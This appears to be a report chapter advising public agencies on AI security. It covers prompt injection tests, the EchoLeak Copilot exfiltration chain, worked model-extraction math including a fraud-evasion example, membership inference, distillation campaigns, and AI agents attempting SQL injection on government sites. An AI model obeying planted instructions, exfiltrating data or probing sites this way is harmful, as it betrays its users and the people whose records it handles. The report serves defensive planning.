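Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack security staff already know. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types SQL into a web form, a poorly written program pastes it into a command, and the database runs it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a fixed command with blanks in it and sends the form's contents separately, so the database never treats those contents as a command.

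David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that it is dangerous to expect a cure for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as one sequence of tokens. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an agency can't accept the risk that remains after limiting what the model can do.

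This argument describes current models correctly, but it doesn't prove that the problem has no solution, and David C says only that developers may never fully prevent it. Perfect separation might also be unnecessary. Most agencies would accept a model that obeyed a planted instruction once in a billion letters. So the argument depends partly on how often attacks succeed, which researchers can measure.

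The comparison also works better for the whole system than for the model. Before any model reads the letter, ordinary software can set the list of permitted actions from the caseworker's request and let the letter supply only the new address. This is very close to a parameterised query. David C recommends safeguards of this kind, which don't depend on a model's judgement, so the disagreement with people who see prompt injection as an old problem is smaller than the title suggests. The letter could still contain a false address, just as a web form can, and the agency would have to check it in the usual way.

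SQL injection became known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, because websites had adopted databases faster than programmers learned to protect them. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern as organisations add language models to most of their software.

### The tests of 2025

The first government figures came in January 2025 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings from ETH Zurich in which an agent handles office work, travel, messaging or banking. The agent receives a legitimate task and encounters data containing a malicious instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

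The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using a sample of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also did well in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

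CAISI also found that, across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single try to 80% after 25 tries. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. Attacks must therefore have failed on most tries for some tasks and succeeded quickly for others, so an average for "prompt injection" can hide the success rate for the task an agency cares about.

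Public contests brought in many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in spring 2025, in which participants used both direct and indirect attacks against 22 models. The security company Gray Swan ran the platform that hosted the contest. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports about one policy violation in every 25 chats on that platform.

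A later contest on the same platform tested only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in late 2025. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

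Although the success rate was only half a percent, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The second figure matters more to an agency, because an attacker can discard failed attempts and use the one that works. However, the participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. An outsider writing to a benefits agency would know less, but could buy the same commercial assistant and practise on it without being slowed by the agency's upload limits.

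Dziemian and colleagues then tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on other models, while attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These results support a shared specialist unit, because a warning about one product would often help agencies that use another. Gray Swan gave the full data to CAISI and the UK institute, but published only 95 of the successful attacks. A single agency's security office would struggle to assemble a comparable dataset.

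### Newer models and stronger attackers

Current models resist the old attacks well. The Decoder reports that browser attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's test scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), in its September 2026 summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, describes that model as the company's most robust yet on the external test.

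Attacks that adapt to the model still succeed much more often than fixed ones. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents that browse the web, using injections taken mostly from real websites. Replayed unchanged, the injections worked on 0.5–4% of tasks. The researchers then had other models revise each attack up to 64 times, using the agent's response as feedback. Success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against five other models.

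The strongest test of a current flagship model came from Google DeepMind a month later. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) attacked the model with 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. Each attack aimed to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the user asks to book a tutoring session, and the attack tries to make the model record somebody's blood pressure.

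| Target model | Scenarios resisted, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1 |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 each |

In these results, the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When they ran on weaker Gemini models and had 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 100 attacks. It resisted 87 within the same limit when the attackers also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. An agency's assistant can therefore become less secure without changing, because attackers have obtained a better model.

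Google had switched off Gemini's usual external protections, so the table describes the models, not the finished products. The harmless goals may also have made the attacks easier, since there was no obvious danger for the model to detect. That is a reason for agencies to take the results more seriously, because changing an address is an ordinary action too. In a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with its external protections on, Kurakin and colleagues succeeded in six of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. That test used a different attacker and different scenarios, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the protections helped.

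The success of a prompt injection depends as much on the setting as on the model. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks through the visible content of web pages succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. An agency that scans letters as images should ask for tests on images, since a supplier's best result may come from a different kind of task.

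These numbers support David C's warning for now. Resistance has improved quickly from one generation of models to the next, but persistent attacks still succeed far too often for an agency to stop worrying about what a model can access.

### Filters and training

A filter is meant to catch the planted instruction before the assistant reads the letter. Chen and colleagues asked 16 models to tell attacked web pages from clean copies of the same pages. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but wrongly flagged 14–15% of the clean pages. At that rate, an agency that received 20,000 honest letters a month would have to hold about 2,800 of them. A small detector that the researchers trained for this task flagged 1.4% of clean pages in their original web format and up to 7.4% in other text formats. But it was trained on the same collection of pages, and it might make more errors on letters to a benefits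 agency.

Filters that look for known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can always reword a request. David C advises agencies to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection. A separate check can still be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues found that in about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model identified it as an attack when asked to look for one.

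Another method marks the letter as untrusted text. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting and combines it with filters and other defenses, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking the text makes attacks harder, but the marks still reach the model as tokens in the same sequence.

Suppliers can train models to ignore planted instructions, and the difference between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon suggests that newer models can resist them much better. An agency normally can't do this training itself, but it can choose a more resistant model, so the choice of model is a decision about security as well as price. A model's general ability is a poor guide to its resistance. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to attack.

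### Limiting what the assistant can do

Least privilege limits the consequences if the model obeys the letter. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the citizen's letter is in the model's input, the assistant could read that citizen's file and propose changes to it, but could not open anybody else's. Ordinary software can enforce this by giving the assistant a temporary account tied to one case number. The planted line might still get the case marked urgent if citizens are allowed to request that.

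Human approval can stop the remaining actions if the approver sees what the assistant is about to do. A model that has followed a planted instruction may leave that instruction out of its summary, and Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent's full record of actions is usually too long for a person to check. The approval screen should therefore show the change as written in the command that will be sent to the record system, for example "set priority to urgent", and not the model's description of it. Staff who must approve hundreds of routine changes a day will probably stop reading them, so approval works best for rare or serious actions.

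The strictest designs keep untrusted text away from decisions. For the address letter, one model with no access to any records would read the letter and fill in a form with a name, a date and a new address. Ordinary software would check that each entry has the right format. A second model, or a fixed program, would then use the form to carry out the caseworker's request without seeing the letter. The form has no box for priority, so the planted line would not be passed on. Kurakin and colleagues name two research systems of this kind, CaMeL and FIDES, which apply security principles to the agent as a whole.

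This works well for a change of address but badly for an open-ended request such as "read the letter and do whatever is needed", where the letter is supposed to influence what happens next. An agency would have to break such work into smaller tasks or leave the decision to a caseworker. It would lose some of the agent's convenience, but that seems reasonable for a system that can change citizens' records.

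None of these limits protects the summary. A letter could cause the assistant to describe weak evidence as strong, and the caseworker might then make the wrong decision even though the model did nothing forbidden. Chen and colleagues found that changing an agent's answer is often easier than changing something in the system. Against Claude Sonnet 5, attacks succeeded 41% of the time for the first goal and 8% for the second. For decisions with legal force, caseworkers should read the original document.

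### Ordinary engineering and specialist testing

| Defence | What it does about the citizen's letter | Who can do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits the assistant to that citizen's file | General security office |
| Human approval | Shows a caseworker the real change before it happens | General security office, with the system owner |
| Logging and alerts | Records commands and flags repeated failures | General security office |
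| Keeping the letter away from decisions | Passes on only the entries in a fixed form | Software engineers, with a specialist to look for gaps |
| Filters | Catch some planted instructions and hold some honest letters | General security office to run, a specialist to test |
| Model training | Makes the model less likely to obey the letter | The supplier, with a specialist to compare models |
| Adversarial training for classifiers | Makes small changes to an image less effective | Someone with machine-learning skill |

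A general security office already understands the most dependable defences against prompt injection. These defences work even if the model follows every planted instruction, and the office can test them by issuing a forbidden command from the assistant's account and checking that the record system blocks it. Prompt injection therefore makes a stronger case than data poisoning for giving the general office responsibility. An agency with little money should start with these defences, provided that the office has the authority to restrict an agent's permissions.

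The office still needs help to learn how much risk remains. A general tester who replayed published attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have reported a success rate of 11%, when attacks designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Finding the higher rate took people who could invent such attacks, and by 2026 this kind of testing also took swarms of AI agents. A good result for an image classifier may likewise mean only that the attack was weak.

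For a purchased assistant, a shared unit could do most of that testing and publish the results by task and number of tries. Each agency would then test its own connections to records, which no outside tester can know in advance. Both would have to repeat the work often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Gray Swan's contest had run six times by August 2026 to keep up with new models and attacks. An agency that tests an assistant only before its authorisation to operate could be relying on a result several generations old.

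## Theft of models and of the data they were trained on

Some attackers want a model's weights, a working copy of the model, or facts about the people in its training data, rather than to change what the model does. Stealing the weights means copying a file. An attacker who can only send queries can still use the answers to build a copy (model extraction) or to learn about people in the training data (membership inference and model inversion). *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) classifies extraction as an attack on the model and the other two as attacks on data. An agency can suffer any of these losses without the others, and a defence against one may not protect against the rest.

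### Stealing the weight file

Copies of the fraud classifier's weights may be stored on the scoring server, in the training environment, in backups and on a contractor's computers. NCSC-IE lists unprotected weights among the weaknesses that make an agency's infrastructure attractive to attackers.

A fraud ring would want the model file so that it could test claims before filing them. Suppose the classifier is a logistic regression and caseworkers investigate claims that score 10% or more. The ring's planned claim scores 35%. In the formula p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), 35% corresponds to s = −0.62 and 10% to s = −2.20, so the ring has to lower s by about 1.58. The stolen file gives a weight of 1.0 to paying rent in cash and 0.7 to having someone else fill in the form. Changing both answers lowers s by 1.7 and the score to 9.0%. The ring files the claim once and the agency pays it. The agency's logs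 contain no failed attempts, because the ring made them on its own computer.

A foreign state might want a border or police model to learn whom the model would flag. It would want an advanced commercial model because the weights would save it the cost of developing its own.

A logistic model with 30 features consists of 31 numbers, which an employee could photograph on a screen. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a tool that monitors outgoing data might detect the transfer. For small models, the agency has to rely on controlling who can open the file.

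Encryption protects the weights on a lost disk or a stolen backup. It doesn't stop an intruder who controls the scoring program, because that program has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by keeping the weights encrypted in memory, where only a protected part of the processor can read them. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth. Those rankings mainly concern companies with very valuable models. A benefits agency would probably gain more from finding and deleting old copies of its models.

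The general security office can do all of this without knowing how the model works. The supplier keeps the purchased assistant's weights, and the supplier's legal duties determine how well it must guard them.

### Copying a fraud model with 31 queries

Now suppose the attacker can't open the file but can send made-up claims to the scoring interface and see exact probabilities. A contractor who tests the interface could do this. For a logistic model with 30 features, each answer gives the attacker one linear equation:

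ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀ + b

The attacker chose the features x and can see p, so the only unknowns are the 30 weights and the constant b. 31 equations are enough to find them, provided that no query is a combination of the others.

The easiest first query is a claim in which every feature is 0. If the model returns 4.74%, the left side is −3.0, so b = −3.0. The attacker then sets "pays rent in cash" to 1 and leaves everything else at 0. If the model returns 11.92%, the left side is −2.0, so the weight for cash rent is 1.0. Another 29 queries give the remaining weights.

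Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues introduced this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Copying logistic models that they had trained on public datasets took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities matched the originals' to within a billionth. They also tried the attack on models they had set up on Amazon's commercial service. Copying one that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and cost 15 cents. It needed more queries because Amazon sorted numbers such as age into ranges, and the researchers first had to find where each range began. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) describes later attacks that also recover a model's architecture and training settings.

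The number of queries needed to copy a model doesn't depend on how much data the agency used to train it. A model trained on 240,000 claims is as easy to copy as one trained on 1,000, if both have 30 features.

An attacker who can read a log of past claims and their exact scores may not need to send any queries, because 31 sufficiently different claims from the log give the same equations. An agency should therefore protect its score logs as carefully as the model's weights.

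### Rounded scores and yes-or-no answers

An agency can make copying harder by returning less detail. If it rounds scores to whole percentages, the two answers in the example become 5% and 12%, and the attacker calculates a weight of 0.95 for cash rent when the true weight is 1.0. More queries would reduce the error. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the probabilities returned by models that sort inputs into several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack that used no probabilities.

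If the interface returns only "investigate" or "pay", the attacker can search for the boundary between the two. They take one claim of each kind, test a claim halfway between them, and keep halving the gap. After ten queries, the gap is about a thousandth of the original. With enough points on the boundary, the attacker can work out the model's weights, up to a common scale. For simple two-way models, this attack took about 2,050 queries on average, or 50 times as many as with exact probabilities. At that ratio, the 30-feature fraud model would take about 1,550 queries.

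The halving method fails if the attacker can only fill in a form with fixed choices, such as cash or bank transfer, because there is nothing halfway between them. The attacker can instead train a copy on the answers so far, ask about the claims on which the copy's predictions are least certain, and train it again. Tramèr and colleagues built copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of test inputs, using 827 queries on average.

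More complex models take more queries to copy. Copying small neural networks took up to 11,125 queries when the models returned probabilities, and about 108,000 when they didn't, for a slightly worse copy. The researchers suspected that ensembles would be harder to copy, but they didn't test any.

An ordinary claimant could not carry out a search of 1,550 queries, but a contractor who can submit claims in bulk could. An offender may also not need a full copy. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a copy that agreed with the original only about 80% of the time was good enough to design inputs that fooled the original.

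### Mass copying of commercial language models

Nobody could realistically solve for billions of weights this way. A company that wants to copy a large language model instead collects its answers and trains another model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models without permission (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had done the same on a larger scale. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of "illicitly" extracting its Claude AI* (Ingham, 2026) reports 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, while *Anthropic Accuses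 Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports 28 million exchanges.

In September, the US government made its own accusation against those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

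There is good reason to believe that copying happens on this scale, because Anthropic traced accounts through network addresses and request data, and other companies confirmed some of its findings. How much the copying helped is less clear. The three agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole. The advisory is also imprecise about dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

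Most of this loss falls on the suppliers. An agency whose assistant uses a model that has been copied is affected indirectly, because an attacker could practise prompt injections on the imitation, where the supplier can't see the attempts. Limiting each account's use does little by itself to prevent copying, since sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a busy office worker could easily reach.

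### Testing whether a person was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. Models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on. The attacker can train several similar models, some with the record and some without, and check which group's scores for that record are closer to the target model's. The test works best on unusual records and on models that have fitted their training data too closely.

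Learning whether someone's record was in the training data matters only if being in the data is itself a secret. Almost every adult is in a national tax database, so learning that someone's return helped train a tax model reveals very little. But if a health agency trains a model only on patients from an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Similarly, if a police model is trained on people under investigation, learning that someone's record was used reveals that they were investigated.

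An attack's average accuracy is a poor guide to this danger. Suppose police train a model on 5,000 people they have investigated, in a city with a million adults. An attack correctly identifies 20% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. An attacker who tests every adult in the city would flag 1,000 people who were investigated and 9,950 who weren't, so only 9% of the flags would be right. If the attack wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else instead, 91% would be right.

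The less accurate version is still dangerous when the attacker has a particular person in mind. If a gang thinks there is a 50% chance that police have investigated one of its members, a positive result would raise that to 95%.

An attack's success rate depends on the model's data and training, so a rate measured on one model is weak evidence about another. An agency can measure its own risk, since it knows which records it used for training and which it held back. A data scientist can run the attack on both sets and count how many training records it correctly identifies while wrongly flagging very few of the others. The agency should do this before it gives outsiders access to the model.

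### Reconstructing training data

In model inversion, the attacker doesn't have a person's record and tries to rebuild it. In the best-known version, the target is a face recognition model that returns a probability for each person it was trained to recognize. The attacker starts with a blank image and keeps adjusting it to raise the probability for one name, until the image looks like that person.

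Earlier researchers had shown that inversion works with about 20,600 queries per face on a model trained on 40 people, or around 800,000 queries for all 40 faces. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries and then ran the inversion on their copy. They recovered all 40 faces, and the results looked the same as those from the original model. An agency that prevents copying therefore also makes inversion harder.

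The experiment used small images and a simple model with a separate output for each person. Many face recognition systems now compare lists of numbers instead and would need a different attack. Inverting a fraud classifier wouldn't identify anyone, because its "fraudulent" category covers thousands of people. It would produce something like a typical fraudulent claim, which could help a fraud ring.

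Some models contain actual training records. Support vector machines, a common type of classifier, keep selected records and compare new cases with them. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a less common model that works similarly and recovered recognisable images of individual handwritten digits from its training data. If an agency trains such a model on patient records, anyone who steals the model file also gets some of those records.

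Language models can repeat passages they have memorised from their training data. If an agency fine-tunes a model on citizens' letters, a user might type the start of a letter and get the rest, including a name and address. The agency can avoid much of this risk by leaving the letters out of training. The model can instead look them up when needed, and the document system can check whether the user may see them.

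### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a calculation can depend on any one person. Imagine training the model twice, once with a person's record and once without it. For every possible result,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

and the same holds with the two swapped. If ε is 0.1, one person can change the probability of any result by at most about 11%. If ε is 1, the limit is a factor of 2.7.

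This also limits membership inference. The share of members that an attack identifies can't be more than e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly flags. With ε at 1 and a false-flag rate of 1%, no attack can identify more than 2.7% of the members, so the attack on the police model would be impossible. At the US Census Bureau's value of 19.61, the factor is about 330 million, so the formula alone guarantees almost no protection, though real protection is usually better than this worst case.

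The agency provides the guarantee by adding random noise, which makes its figures less accurate. The group in the poisoning example files 100 claims a year, 30 of them fraudulent. Suppose each person files one claim and the agency adds noise to the count of fraudulent ones. With ε at 1, the count is off by 1 on average, which hardly matters. With ε at 0.1, it is off by 10 on average, so the group's score could easily come out at 20% or 40%. There is about a 7% chance that noise alone pushes the score below 10%, and then caseworkers would stop investigating the group.

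In a group of 10,000 claims, the same noise would change the score by only about 0.1 percentage points. The loss of accuracy therefore falls mainly on small groups, which may include people with rare diseases or unusual living arrangements. To train a neural network with differential privacy, engineers limit how much each record can change the weights, then add noise to every update. The same trade-off applies, but its size is harder to predict.

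Unlike access control, the guarantee still holds after a thief has taken the weights, but it doesn't prevent model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training program that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about anyone, but an attacker can work out its weights.

### What each defence protects

| Defence | Stolen weight file | Copying through queries | Recovery of personal data through queries |
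|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Keeps most people away from the file | Reduces the number of people who can try | Reduces the number of people who can try |
| Encryption of stored weights | Protects lost disks and backups | No effect | No effect |
| Rate limits | No effect | Slow large attacks, but let 31 queries through | Slow inversion, but may not affect a test of one person |
| Less detailed outputs | No effect | Raise the cost about 50 times for a simple model | Make most attacks weaker |
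| Query monitoring | No effect | Can catch an attack if staff know the pattern | Can catch inversion more easily than a single membership test |
| Differential privacy | Limits what the thief learns about people | No effect | Limits what any attack can learn, at some cost in accuracy |

NCSC-IE recommends most of these measures to public bodies, and also recommends watermarks and legal protections against copying. Those last two can help an owner prove that someone copied a model, but they come too late to stop a fraud ring from using the copy.

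Rate limits suit an agency's internal systems better than a public service like Claude. Each account on the fraud classifier belongs to a known employee or contractor, so an attacker can't easily open thousands more. A limit of 100 queries a day would make a 1,550-query attack take 16 days, which would give the agency time to notice it. The simplest improvement is to stop returning exact scores to anyone who doesn't need them. A data scientist can identify who does, and the general security office can then change the interface.

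### Recognising suspicious queries

The simplest form of the 31-query attack would look odd to a data scientist, because no real claimant leaves every field at zero and no real group of 30 claimants has only one feature each. But a network analyst would see only 31 valid requests from an authorised account. A careful attacker would use realistic claims, which work just as well, and even the data scientist might then miss the attack.

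The yes-or-no attack is harder to hide because it needs many claims close to the threshold, often in pairs that are almost identical. A specialist could write an alert for that pattern, and the general security office could run it with the rest of its monitoring. The specialist would have to revise the alert when the model or the attacks changed. NCSC-IE found that few of the Irish public bodies it surveyed had any monitoring designed for AI.

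For language models, signs of copying often appear only across accounts. In one example from Anthropic, a prompt asks for careful data analysis with complete reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt, but variations of it became suspicious when they arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Other clues included shared payment methods and synchronised timing. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

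The NSA, CISA and FBI advise suppliers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to compare activity across companies and cloud services. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to users suspected of copying a model. That might suit a company protecting a product, but a public agency shouldn't do it with a system that affects people's benefits or liberty, because some of those users will be innocent.

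Specialised monitoring seems to help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data taken by people copying its models by 90–99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) links the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning, the working the model writes before its answer. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), the detectors wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, though customers may have to pay for legitimate requests the system blocks. At that rate, an agency that sends 20,000 requests a month would get fewer than 20 false alarms.

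Anthropic could build these detectors because it sees traffic from all its customers and employs people who know which answers are useful for training. A benefits agency sees only its own queries, so it can reasonably leave the detection of mass copying to the supplier or a shared unit. But only the agency can watch the queries to its fraud classifier.

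## What attackers have done to AI systems in use

Supporters of the general security office expect most real incidents to begin with an ordinary security failure, while supporters of a specialist unit expect some attacks to succeed without one. Laboratory experiments show which attacks are possible, but they can't settle this disagreement because it depends on what attackers choose to do.

The clearest attacks on AI systems at public bodies are frauds against face recognition. The criminals used photographs, videos and disguises, and apparently did not use any of the mathematical methods that researchers study.

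### Frauds against face checks

Gov.br is the login that Brazilians use for many public services. In May 2025, newspapers reported a federal police operation against a gang that had entered about 3,000 Gov.br accounts. Souza Júnior's *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* (2025) lists the gang's tools as deepfakes (fake videos made with AI), simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks.

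The login had a liveness check, which is meant to tell a live person from a picture. According to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025), the gang's artificial faces blinked, smiled and turned at the right moments. The gang then collected money owed to real beneficiaries and took out loans in their names through the social security app.

Two fraudsters in Shanghai had earlier used a similar method against a Chinese government platform. Biometric Update reports that they bought people's photographs and personal data on the black market, animated the faces and hijacked phone cameras. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices worth US$76.2 million, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that keeps ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI, puts the losses at over $77 million in what is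 probably the same case. The real loss may have been much smaller, because the value of a fake invoice isn't the same as the tax lost.

Eric Jaklitsch filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021. The state's benefits agency used a company, ID.me, to verify identities. Jaklitsch wore a curly orange wig to get fake driving licences past its checks, according to The Daily Beast. The agency approved dozens of the claims, and the losses came to at least $3.4 million, according to *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California. If the licences carried his own photograph, the face comparison was correct and the mistake was accepting fake licences.

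Police or fraud investigators ended all three schemes. In California, ID.me's investigators identified Jaklitsch and referred him to federal law enforcement. A specialist could have tested the Brazilian and Chinese liveness checks with animated photographs before launch. A general security office could have made the app refuse phones with a hijacked camera. Jaklitsch had the benefits sent to addresses he controlled, so a search for repeated addresses, which requires no knowledge of AI or computer security, might have exposed him.

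The method still works in some places. In April 2026, Brazilian police broke up another gang that had used deepfakes to pass telephone companies' face checks, according to a short AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026).

### AI agents at government websites

AI agents attacked several public bodies in 2026. DiMolfetta reports that agents reached data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (*OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, 2026). Kovacs describes attempted attacks on the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada (*AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites*, 2026). The agents seem to have been looking for public data, and researchers linked some of them to OpenAI.

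The targets in these cases were ordinary websites, not an agency's AI. The defence against SQL injection is the same whether a person or a model enters the command. The incidents give the general office more work, but they are little help in deciding who should protect a fraud classifier.

### EchoLeak and other flaws in Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that appears throughout the US federal inventory. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim published the details on 11 June. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

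*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The attacker emailed an employee instructions for Copilot, worded like a normal request to a colleague so that Microsoft's filter for prompt injections would miss them. When the employee later asked Copilot about related work, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer.

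A second Microsoft filter removed outside links but missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's browser then tried to load the image automatically. A browser rule blocked unknown websites, so the attacker sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allowed. The information reached the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Reddy and Gujral call this the first prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but researchers carried it out. Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. Microsoft can judge this better than its customers can, though a leak disguised as an image request would be easy to overlook.

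The model followed the email's instructions, which is a problem specific to AI. The faulty link filter and the permissive browser rule were ordinary web security mistakes. Reddy and Gujral match each step of the attack to controls in NIST's catalogue, such as least privilege and limits on information flow. This supports the idea that familiar controls can stop a prompt injection from doing harm. But an agency's general office could not have repaired Microsoft's filters, and it had no reason to suspect a problem until Microsoft or Aim told it. Specialists who tested the product for many customers had the best chance of finding the flaw, which is how Aim found it.

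*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, found before EchoLeak, that also let a malicious email extract information from an inbox, although the user had to click on a link. A researcher reported it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records a further flaw that could disclose information. According to Microsoft, customers don't need to do anything, but an agency can't learn from the notice whether anyone has already read its documents.

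### Break-ins through the software around the model

Attackers have used flaws in AI frameworks, the software on which developers build and run models. According to NCSC-IE, attackers in 2024 exploited several previously unknown flaws in Ray, a framework that spreads AI work across many computers, and ran their own code on the machines and stole proprietary data. Its source is a March 2024 Forbes article about break-ins at hundreds of AI servers.

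No patch exists for a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, but an agency could still have protected itself by keeping its Ray servers off the public internet. That is normal work for a general security office, and knowing how the models worked would have made little difference.

The evidence on Langflow, a tool for connecting models to other programs, is less clear. NCSC-IE says that a flaw exposed thousands of installations in January 2025, but the entry it cites is CVE-2026-33017. The first number in a CVE identifier is normally the year it was assigned, so NCSC-IE probably either has the wrong date or cites a different Langflow flaw. NCSC-IE also doesn't say that anyone used the flaw.

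Attackers have also exploited stolen credentials and broad permissions. The software company Box reports that attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner, in February 2026. They returned within a month and stole credentials, which they used to tamper with LiteLLM, a popular library that connects programs to language models. Attackers got into the company Vercel because one employee had granted a third-party AI tool every permission it asked for. Box has a commercial interest in these risks because it sells software to businesses that worry about them, but both problems are familiar to general security teams.

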